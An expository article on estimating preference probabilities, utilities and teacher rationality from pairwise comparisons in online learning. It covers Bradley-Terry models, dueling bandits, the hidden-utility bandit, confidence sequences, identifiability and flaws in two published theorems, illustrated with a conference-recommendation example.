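# Estimating preference parameters online when utilities cannot be observed

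## A learner that sees choices but never utilities

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what someone values from the choices they make between options, called items. A learner, usually a computer program, asks a teacher questions of the form "which of these two is better?" The teacher may be a person or a measuring instrument. Each item has a utility, a number for how good it is. The teacher's choices depend on these utilities, which the learner never sees.

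In the online form of the problem, answers arrive one at a time, and the learner has to act before it has them all. In each round it asks a question or takes an action, sees the answer or outcome, and updates its estimates to guide its next choice. For instance, a program that recommends research papers can spend a day either asking a professor whether theory or applied papers would help a student more, or recommending something based on its current estimates. It cannot do both on the same day, so even a free question uses a day it could have spent making a recommendation.

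In the textbook model of online decisions, the multi-armed bandit, a learner pulls one of several arms and observes a numerical reward. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, point out that in many applications it is hard or impossible to put such a number on an option. In web search, for example, a page of results has some value to the person who reads it, but the search engine can't observe that value. Raw clicks are a poor substitute because people click on the top results whether or not they are relevant. But a search engine can mix the results of two ranking methods on one page and see which method's results draw more clicks. This gives a usable comparison without measuring value, and Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, built a learning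 problem on it. Yue, Broder and colleagues, in *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, add the examples of the taste of food and the attractiveness of products. These have no natural scale, but most people can say which of two options they prefer.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training language models to give answers that people like, is another case. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score, to many of these marks. "Reward" here means what "utility" means above. The annotators never write a reward down, and according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the fitting procedure only requires the reward model to rank pairs correctly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the reward as a latent quantity, which the statistician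 has to infer from the comparisons.

### The choice model

Teachers make mistakes, and the same teacher may answer the same question differently on two occasions. A single answer therefore does not settle which item is better. The learner needs a rule that connects the utilities to the frequency of each answer. The preference probability, P(i over j), is the chance that a given teacher picks item i over item j when asked. If it is 0.8, the teacher will pick i in about 80 of 100 separate askings. The most common rule for it is

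P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j)))).

U(i) and U(j) are the utilities of the two items, and their difference is the utility gap. The teacher's rationality parameter, β (beta), is zero or positive and measures how strongly the choices follow the gap. At β = 0, the exponent is zero for any pair of items, so the formula gives 1/2 and the teacher chooses at random. As β grows, the teacher picks the better item more reliably.

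If two items have utilities 8 and 5 and a teacher has β = 0.5, the utility gap is 3 and the teacher picks the better item with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.5 × 3)), or about 0.818. If the utilities were 8 and 7, that probability would fall to about 0.622.

The formula becomes simpler on another scale. The odds of a choice are p/(1 − p), where p is the preference probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds are zero when p is one half, positive when the teacher favours i and negative when the teacher favours j. In these terms the whole model is

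log-odds of i over j = β × (U(i) − U(j)).

For the teacher above, the odds are 0.818/0.182, or about 4.5, and their logarithm is the 1.5 used in the calculation. When β is 1, the log-odds equal the utility gap, and the formula is called the Bradley-Terry model. Researchers call the version with β as a multiplier the Boltzmann-rational model. The S-shaped curve that turns a gap into a probability is the link function, which in this formula is the logistic function.

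Log-odds also add up along a chain of items. Suppose the same teacher compares the item worth 5 with a third item worth 1. The gap is 4 and the log-odds are 2. Under the model, the log-odds for the items worth 8 and 1 must then be 1.5 + 2 = 3.5, a probability of 0.971, and the learner can work this out without asking about that pair. This prediction is only as accurate as the model. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect more than twenty arguments that lead to the formula. One of them, which they trace to I. J. Good in 1955, derives the Bradley-Terry model from the assumption that odds multiply along every chain, which is the same as log-odds adding.

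*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends reading the logistic choice model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, in which the utility stands for whatever the annotator is responding to. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) concede that the model leaves out much of human decision-making. They defend it because it captures one important fact, that people err more often when two options are close in value, and they think this probably accounts for its practical success. This is a fair defence of the curve's general shape but a weaker one of its exact values, which a learner needs in order to estimate the size of the gap between two utilities.

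### Origins

The idea that inconsistent answers carry information about distance comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone observed that one person judging the same two handwriting samples on different occasions will not always prefer the same one. He supposed that the impression each sample produces fluctuates between occasions, and computed the distance between two samples from the proportion of judgments in favour of each. His link function was the normal curve. The logistic version appeared two years later in Zermelo's paper on chess, *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*. Zermelo wanted to rate players who had not all met each other equally often. He gave each player a positive strength and set the chance that one beats another to the first player's strength divided by the sum of both. The logarithms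 of these strengths are utilities in the present sense, with β equal to 1. Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928* describes a field that lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, until Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula independently in 1952. They were interested in taste tests, and in one of their examples two judges compare roast pork from pigs on three different diets. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* (1982) credits Zermelo with priority and explains that pairs suit this kind of work because judging is easier, and the palate tires less, when there are few samples to taste at a time. Hamilton and colleagues report that models fitted with Thurstone's curve and with Zermelo's usually come out very similar.

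For most of this history, statisticians worked from a finished table of results, and the online version of the problem is much more recent. In the dueling bandits problem, which Yue and Joachims introduced in 2009, the learner chooses two options in each round and sees only which one wins. Its regret, the running total of what it has lost by not choosing the best option, depends on how likely the best option would have been to beat the two it chose. Each comparison therefore gives the learner information but can also add to its regret. When a search engine compares rankings, for example, its users have to look at those rankings even if better ones exist.

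### The hidden-utility bandit

Freedman and colleagues separated the two in a framework they released as a preprint in 2023 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Their hidden-utility bandit consists of items, arms and teachers. Each arm is an action that yields an item at random from a fixed distribution. Each teacher has a rationality parameter and a price per question.

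At each step the learner either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees which item comes out and receives that item's utility, but does not see the utility's value. If it asks a teacher, it pays the teacher's price, receives no item, and sees a pair of items and which one the teacher chose. In the basic version the learner picks the teacher, and a fixed random rule picks the pair. The goal is to collect as much utility as possible over the whole run, with later utility discounted.

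The paper illustrates this with fruit. A learner pulls one arm and gets an apple, which has a utility of 8, then pulls another and gets a banana, which has a utility of 2. It sees the fruit but not the utilities, so it has no reason yet to prefer either arm. It uses the third step to ask an expert instead of pulling an arm, learns that apples are better, and pulls the first arm from then on.

At the start, the learner knows neither the utilities nor the distributions behind the arms. It can learn the distributions by pulling arms and counting the outcomes, but it can learn about the utilities only from teachers. The definition assumes that the learner knows every teacher's β in advance. Freedman and colleagues themselves call that assumption unrealistic and give a method for estimating β.

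The paper also assumes that all teachers share one set of utilities, so they can differ in how often they err but not in what they value. The assumption is false for a panel of people with conflicting interests, a case the paper leaves to social choice theory, the study of how to combine different people's preferences. It is more plausible when the teachers are instruments, as in the paper's second application, where they are COVID-19 tests that differ in accuracy and price.

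Most deployed systems that learn from human feedback reportedly use a simpler process, in which they collect a fixed batch of comparisons, fit a reward model to it, and only then train a policy on the result. They also treat all the answers as if they came from one teacher with one β, although annotators and researchers in three well-known projects disagreed with each other 23% to 37% of the time.

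### The conference example

In the paper's first application, a recommender system serves a PhD student who wants to read papers from AI conferences. The items are three types of paper, listed here with their utilities for this student: Application (8), Benchmark (5) and Theory (1). The arms are the conferences ICLR, ICML and AAAI. Each day the system either recommends a conference, from which the student reads a random paper, or asks a professor to compare two paper types. The professors charge nothing, but the student reads no paper on a day when the system asks a question. Freedman and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily, so the proportions below don't describe the real conferences.

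| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| ICML | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The expected utility of a conference is the average utility of its papers. For ICLR it is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6. The system could learn the proportions by counting papers, so for simplicity we assume it knows them. It cannot see the utilities or the last column. Because every conference offers a mixture, ranking the three paper types is not enough to find the best conference. If Application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, they would still rank first, but ICML would have a slightly higher expected utility than ICLR.

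The paper has three professors, with β equal to 0, 0.01 and 50. Professor 1 guesses at random, Professor 2 does hardly better, and Professor 3 almost never errs. Because these extreme values make the arithmetic awkward, the table adds a fourth professor with β = 0.5, who does not appear in the paper but is used in later calculations. The probabilities in the table follow from the choice model.

| Professor | β | Application over Benchmark | Benchmark over Theory | Application over Theory |
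|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| 3 | 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 (invented) | 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.881 | 0.971 |

The entries for Professor 3 are rounded, but the chance of an error is below one in 10^65 for every pair, so in practice this professor's choices reveal the order of the paper types but not the distances between them. Professor 4 sometimes gets the order wrong, more often for Application and Benchmark, which are 3 apart, than for Application and Theory, which are 7 apart.

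The quantity to estimate from such answers depends on the recommender's task. To predict Professor 4's next choice between Application and Benchmark, the recommender needs only the preference probability, 0.818. That probability is a long-run frequency, so the recommender can estimate it by counting answers, without any theory of utilities.

The learner needs the utilities, or at least the gaps between them, to choose a conference. Utilities also summarise the comparisons compactly. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities, which the model describes with n − 1 free parameters. For 100 items, that is 99 parameters for 4,950 probabilities.

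The recommender needs each professor's reliability, β, to decide how much weight to give an answer and whom to ask next. Utilities and reliabilities are harder to estimate than probabilities because the choice model contains only the product of β and the utility gap. Log-odds of 1.5, for example, fit a gap of 3 with a β of 0.5 as well as a gap of 1.5 with a β of 1.

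## Estimating one preference probability from repeated comparisons

Suppose the recommender repeatedly asks Professor 4 whether an Application paper or a Benchmark paper is better for this student. If Application wins w of n comparisons, the obvious estimate of the preference probability P is the share of wins, w/n. Freedman and colleagues use this estimate in their simplest algorithm, which keeps a separate share for every combination of teacher and pair. Professor 4's true probability is 0.818, so 100 answers should contain about 82 wins. The standard error of the share, its typical distance from P, is √(P(1 − P)/n), or 0.039 for 100 answers.

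The recommender can't calculate that figure exactly, because it doesn't know P. Hoeffding's inequality, which according to Busa-Fekete and colleagues is the usual tool in bandit research, works for any P. It caps the chance that the share misses P by ε or more at 2exp(−2nε²). A recommender that accepts a failure probability of δ sets this expression equal to δ and solves for n:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

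For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, ε and δ are both 0.05. The numerator is ln 40, or 3.69, the denominator is 0.005, and the recommender needs about 738 answers. Halving the error to 0.025 quadruples the number to 2,952. Raising the confidence to 99% while keeping the error at 0.05 increases it less, to 1,060. The formula is conservative because it has to hold for every P. The normal approximation gives 385 answers when P is one half and 229 when it is 0.818.

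Finding out which type the professor prefers can take far fewer answers. The share only has to be on the correct side of one half, so the error can be as large as the distance from P to one half. The same formula gives 19 answers for Professor 4 and about 33,000 for Professor 2, whose probability is 0.507. No number of answers is enough for Professor 1, because Professor 1 guesses.

### When answers are not like coin tosses

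These calculations treat the answers as tosses of a single biased coin. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption precisely. Given everything so far, including the learner's choice of pair, the next answer favours item i with the same probability P(i over j). So earlier answers must not influence later ones, the teacher's preferences must not drift, and the order in which the two items appear must not affect the answer.

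People can easily break the first two conditions. A professor who remembers answering "Application" yesterday will probably say it again today, and then 738 answers may carry little more information than one. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which 30 people chose between snacks and saw some pairs twice. People repeated their choice more often when the pair reappeared sooner. The choices fitted a model in which each decision raised the value of the chosen snack by about 18 cents and lowered the other's by the same amount, on a scale from zero to three dollars. If that model is right, asking the question changes the quantity the learner wants to measure.

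Inconsistency alone does not show that preferences have changed. Two independent answers from Professor 4 agree with probability P² + (1 − P)², which is only 0.70. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgments of AI responses after three days, and the researchers set aside the "slightly better" verdicts because they were so inconsistent. The choice model predicts such inconsistency for close pairs even if preferences stay fixed. Agreement that declines over time, as with the snacks, is better evidence of drift.

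Birnbaum (2012), in *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, looked for such patterns in the data of 18 people who had each answered ten questions 20 times. He counted the reversals between every pair of rounds, then shuffled each question's answers among the rounds and counted again. Shuffling should make no difference if answers are independent and stable, but eight of the 18 deviated significantly on at least one of his two tests. Other researchers dispute the result, partly because they think the tests' false-alarm rate is unknown.

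*Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment* (Wilcox, 2024) tested whether repeated choices are independent by having 204 people choose between lotteries. Twelve pairs appeared twice, fifty questions apart, with a different question just before each time. Wilcox found neither drift nor any influence of the preceding choice, although the test could not detect longer-range dependence. A learner can likewise put other questions between repeats. It should also store the answers in order, because a professor who says "Benchmark" ten times and then "Application" ten times gives each option about the same share of wins as one who guesses.

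Presentation order matters most when the teacher is an AI model. The human annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) showed no bias towards the first or second response. With the AI judges in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random error alone cannot explain this rate, because two independent answers unaffected by order would differ with probability 2P(1 − P), which is at most one half. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that swapping changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs across four judges.

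Repeating the question in the same order will not reveal this bias. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), an AI judge compared human-edited videos with AI-edited ones. Repeated runs in the same order agreed 83% to 87% of the time, but the human-edited video won 55.6% of comparisons when it came first and 20.2% when it came second.

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask in both orders and average the win rates. This cancels the bias but can shrink the estimated preference. Suppose a judge's log-odds for an item are 1.5, and appearing first adds 2 while appearing second subtracts 2. The item then wins 97.1% of the time when it appears first and 37.8% when it appears second. The average is 67.4%, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.73, about half the true value. Averaging the two log-odds instead, 3.5 and −0.5, gives 1.5. This works if order shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, as in the Bradley-Terry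 models with an order effect that *DIAL* (2026) describes.

An AI judge's settings also affect its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) put 29 comparisons to two older OpenAI models 50 times each, and on average 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero cut this to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases. The preference probability therefore depends on the model, its prompt and its settings. A temperature of zero makes the judge more consistent, but it also removes random errors that a learner could use to estimate the size of a utility gap.

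### Stopping at will

The figure of 738 answers also assumes the recommender fixes n before it starts. An online learner would ideally check the result after every answer and stop once it seems clear, but then n depends on the answers. Busa-Fekete and colleagues warn that this can bias the share of wins.

The bias can be large. If the recommender questions Professor 1, who guesses, and stops as soon as Application is ahead, half of the runs end after one answer with a share of 1. The rest continue until Application takes the lead, which is certain to happen eventually. Every run therefore ends with a share above one half, and the average share is π/4, or about 0.785, almost what an unbiased count would give for Professor 4.

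Error intervals fail for a related reason. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing P at a single sample size chosen in advance. Each time the interval is checked again after more comparisons, it has another chance to miss, and with unlimited checks it is certain to miss at some point. A learner that can stop at any time may stop when the interval misses P.

The learner needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each n, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain P. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that an ordinary interval meets its guarantee for each n separately, whereas a confidence sequence has "for all n" inside the probability statement. The guarantee therefore holds under any stopping rule the learner uses.

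The simplest construction, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) also uses, divides the permitted failure probability among all sample sizes. For example, the learner can allow a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)) at the nth answer. These amounts add up to δ over all n, so the chance that any of the intervals misses the true probability is at most δ. Putting them into Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±√(ln(2n(n + 1)/δ)/(2n)).

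Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derive a tighter one. For answers coded as 0 or 1, their formula becomes

w/n ± 0.85 √((ln ln(2n) + 0.72 ln(10.4/δ)) / n).

| Interval at 95% confidence | Half-width at 738 answers | Answers for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, n fixed in advance | 0.050 | 738 |
| Hoeffding, δ divided over all n | 0.107 | 4,062 |
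| Howard and colleagues | 0.076 | 1,717 |

Letting the learner stop at any time thus multiplies the worst-case number of answers by about 2.3, though it may stop much sooner on an easy question. The share is still biased under such stopping rules. In the example with Professor 1, the recommender would still report a share of 1 after a single win, but the interval around it would run from 0 to 1.

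### From shares to log-odds

Utility gaps depend on the log-odds, so the learner has to convert its estimate. If Application wins 88 of 100 comparisons, the estimated odds are 0.88/0.12, or 7.33, and the log-odds are 1.99. A small error in P changes the log-odds by that error divided by P(1 − P). Dividing the standard error of the share by the same quantity gives the standard error of the log-odds:

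1 / √(nP(1 − P)).

Substituting 0.88 for the unknown P gives a standard error of 0.31. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 1.39 to 2.60. If the answers came from Professor 4, whose β is 0.5, the corresponding interval for the utility gap would be 2.8 to 5.2, which contains the true gap of 3. Even with a hundred answers, the upper end of this interval is almost twice the lower end.

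Log-odds are hard to estimate for lopsided pairs. With a hundred answers at P = 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 for the share and 0.2 for the log-odds. At P = 0.99, it falls to 0.01 for the share but rises to 1 for the log-odds.

If Application wins all 100 comparisons, the estimated odds are 1/0 and the log-odds are infinite. Statisticians avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small number to both counts before dividing. Adding one half gives ln(100.5/0.5), or 5.30, and adding one gives 4.62. The choice hardly matters for 88 wins, where the same two additions give 1.96 and 1.92, but for 100 wins the estimate depends mostly on the number added. The data alone give only a lower limit, which at 95% confidence is about 0.97 for P and 3.5 for the log-odds.

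Freedman and colleagues' simplest algorithm converts shares into gaps without smoothing, so it estimates an infinite gap when one option wins every comparison. Their Theorem 4.2 guarantees that its estimates approach the true utilities as the number of steps grows without limit. This guarantee has no practical value with Professor 3 as the teacher, because the first error between Application and Benchmark would take more than 10^65 answers on average.

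### Many pairs at once

With N items, the learner can arrange the probabilities in a preference matrix, with P(i over j) in row i and column j. Diagonal entries are one half, and P(j over i) is 1 − P(i over j), so the learner has to estimate only one entry per pair. For 100 items, asking 738 times about each of the 4,950 pairs takes 3.65 million answers. Each estimate still has a 5% chance of being off by more than 0.05. To keep all of them within 0.05 with 95% confidence, the learner can divide δ by 4,950, which raises the total to about 12 million answers.

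The Bradley-Terry model has only 99 free parameters for the same items, and the conference example shows why so few are enough. Suppose Professor 4 compares Application with Benchmark 100 times and Benchmark with Theory 100 times. Adding the two estimated log-odds gives an estimate of the log-odds for Application over Theory, with a standard error of 0.40. Comparing Application with Theory directly 200 times gives a standard error of 0.42. The indirect estimate is slightly more accurate, and the same answers also measure the Application-Benchmark and Benchmark-Theory gaps. Fitting many items jointly combines answers from across the matrix in the same way.

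The saving depends on log-odds adding up, and a teacher can rank items consistently without meeting that condition. In an example from Deb and colleagues, item 1 beats item 2 with probability 0.55, item 2 beats item 3 with probability 0.95, and item 1 beats item 3 with probability 0.80. The model predicts 0.96 for the third probability from the first two, and collecting more answers would not remove the discrepancy. Item 1 is more likely than not to beat each of the others, but item 2 wins more comparisons overall when every pair is compared equally often. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to such data ranks items by total wins, so it would put item 2 first. A preference matrix can even contain cycles, which no set of utilities can reproduce.

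A learner that doesn't rely on the model can still avoid measuring the whole matrix. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, assume only that one item beats every other more than half the time. Their algorithm looks for a strong opponent for each remaining item and discards the items that lose clearly, so it can skip most close comparisons. It finds the best item but doesn't estimate the sizes of the gaps, which the recommender needs.

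### Two theorems about the number of questions

Freedman and colleagues also offer two bounds on the total number of questions, t, but both proofs contain errors. In both bounds, κ is the desired confidence and p is the worst-case accuracy, which is the smallest chance of a correct answer across all teachers and pairs.

Theorem 4.3 gives an upper bound on the number of questions a learner needs, t ≤ r(1 − p)/(pκ), where r is the number of correct answers required to learn the utilities. With r = 10, p = 0.9 and κ = 0.95, the bound is 1.2 questions, which is impossible because ten correct answers take at least ten questions. This happens partly because the proof counts only the wrong answers that come before the last correct one. The proof also uses the probability of exactly t wrong answers, when it should use the probability that t questions are enough. This puts κ in the denominator, so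 a higher required confidence lowers the bound. Markov's inequality, which the proof uses, gives a valid bound of r/(p(1 − κ)), or about 222 questions, while an exact calculation gives 13.

Theorem 4.4 gives t ≥ N(N − 1) log(κ/p) / (2 log(1 − p)) as a lower bound on the number of questions needed to get at least one correct answer about every pair. For a single pair, the proof starts from (1 − p)^t p ≥ κ and takes logarithms to get t log(1 − p) ≥ log(κ/p). Dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative, should reverse the inequality, but the proof does not reverse it. The bound is therefore negative whenever κ is larger than p, as it is for Professor 4 with three paper types at 95% confidence, where the bound is −0.26.

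Reversing the sign would not fix the theorem, because it starts from the chance of t wrong answers followed by a correct one. Instead, the chance that all t answers are wrong, (1 − p)^t, must be at most 1 − κ. This gives t ≥ ln(1 − κ)/ln(1 − p) for each pair, or two questions for Professor 4's hardest pair.

Even the corrected bound gives only the probability of at least one correct answer, which is the wrong measure because the recommender can't tell which answers are correct. Professor 1 will give at least one correct answer in five guesses 97% of the time, but the recommender will learn nothing from them. Freedman and colleagues say that p must exceed one half for the bounds to be informative, and that one teacher with β above zero and one pair with unequal utilities are enough to ensure this. But p is a minimum over teachers and pairs, so every teacher must have β above zero and every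 pair must have unequal utilities. In their conference example, Professor 1 lowers p to exactly one half.

One correct answer per pair reveals at most the order of the items, which is not enough to choose between ICLR and ICML. Suppose the recommender knows β and the other two utilities, and needs to find out whether Application papers are worth 8 or 6. Professor 4 picks Application over Benchmark 82% of the time if they are worth 8 and 62% of the time if they are worth 6, so by Hoeffding's formula 194 answers are enough to tell which. Professor 2 would have to give about 295,000 answers, and no number of answers from Professor 3 would be enough, because Professor 3 picks Application every time in both cases.

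## What must be known to turn probabilities into utilities

Suppose the recommender has asked Professor 4 enough questions to know all three preference probabilities exactly. Their log-odds are 1.5 for Application over Benchmark, 2 for Benchmark over Theory and 3.5 for Application over Theory. These numbers do not determine the utilities, because every row of this table fits them perfectly.

| | Application | Benchmark | Theory | β |
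|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 8 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 added to each utility | 18 | 15 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Utilities doubled, β halved | 16 | 10 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Theory at zero, β at one | 3.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Adding 10 to every utility leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Doubling the utilities doubles the gaps, but halving β cancels the effect. In general, if utilities U and rationality β fit the probabilities, then so do cU + b and β/c, for any constant b and any positive c. No other utilities and rationality fit, because any U′ and β′ that give the same log-odds satisfy β′(U′(i) − U′(j)) = β(U(i) − U(j)) for every pair. Dividing by β′ shows that U′ is U multiplied by β/β′, plus a constant.

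Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine it. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to preference models and usually omits β from its formulas because rescaling the rewards has the same effect. Comparisons identify the product of β and each gap, and therefore the order of the items and the ratios between gaps, such as the 3 to 4 ratio of the Application-Benchmark gap to the Benchmark-Theory gap in every row. With N items there are N + 1 unknowns, counting β, but comparisons determine only N − 1 independent combinations of them, so the learner still lacks the zero and the unit of the utility scale.

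Without the unit, a learner can't tell whether a teacher chooses carefully or has strong preferences. The same problem arises in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025), which infers the payoffs of a game from how people play it. A precise player with little at stake behaves exactly like an erratic player with a lot at stake. When the noise differs between contexts, each context has its own free unit. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026), for example, each prompt to a language model has its own noise level, so equal log-odds on two prompts don't show whether the utility gaps are equal.

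### What a prior adds

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability of the observed answers under each setting of the parameters. Settings with the same products of β and the gaps have the same likelihood, so they form a ridge of constant height on a plot of the likelihood. The learner can locate the ridge from the answers, but must rely on the prior alone to estimate the position along it.

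The true gap between Application and Benchmark is 3. Suppose a learner considers only this pair, and its priors for β and the gap are independent and lognormal, each with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale. Before any answers, its 95% interval for the gap is 0.14 to 7.1. Infinitely many answers fix the product of β and the gap at 1.5, but the interval for the gap only narrows to 0.31 to 4.9, with a median of 1.22. If the learner's prior for the gap instead had a median of 4, the same answers would give a median of 2.45.

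Adding items can narrow the interval further, but only through the prior. If the prior gives utilities a standard deviation of 1 across items, the learner can estimate β from the spread of the log-odds. With hundreds of items the interval will be very narrow, but if the assumed standard deviation is wrong, the estimate of β will be wrong by the same factor.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a learner that estimates how much a user cares about each of several qualities of a text. If the comparisons carry no information about some direction in the space of weights, the learner's beliefs about that direction, given the other directions, stay the same as in the prior. With 29 qualities whose weights sum to one, there are 28 directions, and ten comparisons can inform at most ten of them. In simulations, the paper's 90% intervals nevertheless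 contained the true values 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. But the simulated users' weights came from the same prior that the learner used, so the simulations don't test how the intervals perform when the prior is wrong.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) uses a normal prior to select the smallest parameters that fit a model with a flat direction of this kind. It recommends reporting only the differences between those parameters, which the data can inform, and never their absolute levels. The same advice suits utilities that a learner has estimated without an anchor (outside knowledge that fixes the zero or the unit).

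### Which pairs the teacher has to compare

So far the recommender has had the probability for every pair. It needs fewer, because log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, but the compared pairs must link all the items. If a professor compares Application with Benchmark, and Theory with a fourth type called Survey, but never compares an item from one group with an item from the other, the zero point of each group's utilities can be chosen separately. The recommender could add 100 to the utilities of both Theory and Survey without changing any probability it can observe.

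With a limited number of answers, linking the items is not enough. The standard method of fitting the model, maximum likelihood, chooses the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. Sometimes no finite utilities do so. Suppose the professor's answers are:

| Pair | Wins |
|---|---|
| Application against Benchmark | 7 to 3 |
| Theory against Survey | 6 to 4 |
| Application against Theory | 5 to 0 |
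| Benchmark against Survey | 5 to 0 |

The pairs link all four types, and every type has both won and lost. But Application and Benchmark have never lost to Theory or Survey. Raising the utilities of Application and Benchmark by the same amount does not change the probability of the first two rows, but it makes the last two more probable. If the log-odds within each group match the observed wins, the chance of ten straight wins across the groups is 0.20 when the log-odds of Application over Theory are 2, 0.79 when they are 4, and 0.97 when they are 6. The likelihood keeps rising as the groups move further apart, so the estimated distance between them is infinite.

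A unique, finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten an item in the other. Ford found this condition in 1957, and Fang and colleagues restate it in their survey. One win for Survey over Benchmark would satisfy it here, although the estimated distance between the groups would then depend heavily on that one answer. Smoothing also satisfies it, since adding half a win to both sides of every compared pair guarantees wins in both directions. So does a prior that discourages extreme utilities. With either remedy, the estimated distance depends largely on the remedy itself, as it does for a single pair that one item always wins.

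A learner can reach a finite estimate sooner by comparing items that are close in value. Professor 4 takes 5.5 answers on average to make a first mistake when comparing Application with Benchmark, and 8.4 when comparing Benchmark with Theory, but 34 when comparing Application with Theory. Professor 3 practically never errs, so Ford's condition will fail however the recommender arranges the pairs.

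### Fixing the zero

The simplest way to fix the zero point is to set the utility of one reference item to zero. Given Professor 4's β, setting Theory to zero gives utilities of 7, 4 and 0 for the three types. Another common rule requires the utilities to sum to zero, which gives 3.33, 0.33 and −3.67. Fang and colleagues report that the sum rule has been recommended because it minimises the variance of the estimates. With a reference item, any error in measuring that item affects all the other utilities.

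Both rules are conventions, so neither can be false as long as the recommender uses only the differences between utilities. It would be a mistake for it to treat the numbers as actual utilities and conclude, for example, that reading a Theory paper is worth no more than reading nothing. To measure how much a Theory paper is worth compared with reading nothing, the recommender would have to include "no paper" among the options that the professor compares. If it knows from another source that a Theory paper is worth 1, it can recover the true utilities by adding 1 to each of 7, 4 and 0.

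### Fixing the unit

If β is known, the learner can divide the log-odds by it to get the utility gaps, here 1.5/0.5 = 3 and 2/0.5 = 4. If the learner uses β = 1 by mistake, it gets 1.5 and 2. This error shrinks all gaps by the same factor but preserves their order and ratios. In the Bradley-Terry model, where β is 1, one unit of utility is the gap at which the teacher picks the better item with probability 0.731.

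If the recommender doesn't know β, it can work it out from one known utility gap. Suppose it knows that Application papers are worth exactly 3 more than Benchmark papers. The log-odds for that pair are 1.5, so β is 1.5/3 = 0.5, and the recommender can convert every other log-odds into a gap. Freedman and colleagues use this step to estimate β in Theorem 6.1. Any error in the measured log-odds carries over to the other gaps. After 100 answers, the log-odds of 1.5 have a standard error of 0.26, or 17%, so β is also uncertain by about 17%. The best pair to use is one where the teacher picks the better item about 92% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 2.4. If the items are closer in utility, the log-odds are small compared with their error, and if they are further apart, mistakes are too rare to count accurately.

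Knowing the lowest and highest utilities fixes the zero, the unit and β all at once, provided that some items actually have those utilities. Write L(i, j) for the log-odds of i over j, x for the best item and y for the worst. Then

β = L(x, y) / (u_max − u_min), and

U(i) = u_min + (u_max − u_min) × L(i, y) / L(x, y).

With 1 and 8 as the extremes, β is 3.5/7 = 0.5 and Benchmark is worth 1 + 7 × 2/3.5 = 5. Suppose instead that the recommender has only the range of possible relevance scores, 0 to 10, and sets the best and worst paper types to those limits. It then estimates utilities of 10, 5.7 and 0, and a β of 0.35. The ratios between the gaps are still right, but every gap is too wide and the professor looks less reliable than he or she is.

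Helzner measures how closely an agent's choices follow expected utility, including the choices of language models that sort insurance claims, on a scale where the worst outcome in the experiment has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Because the scale depends on the experiment's outcomes, Helzner compares sensitivities only within one design. If one agent's best outcome were a small prize and another's were a fortune, both would have a top utility of 1, so equal values of β would not mean that the agents cared equally.

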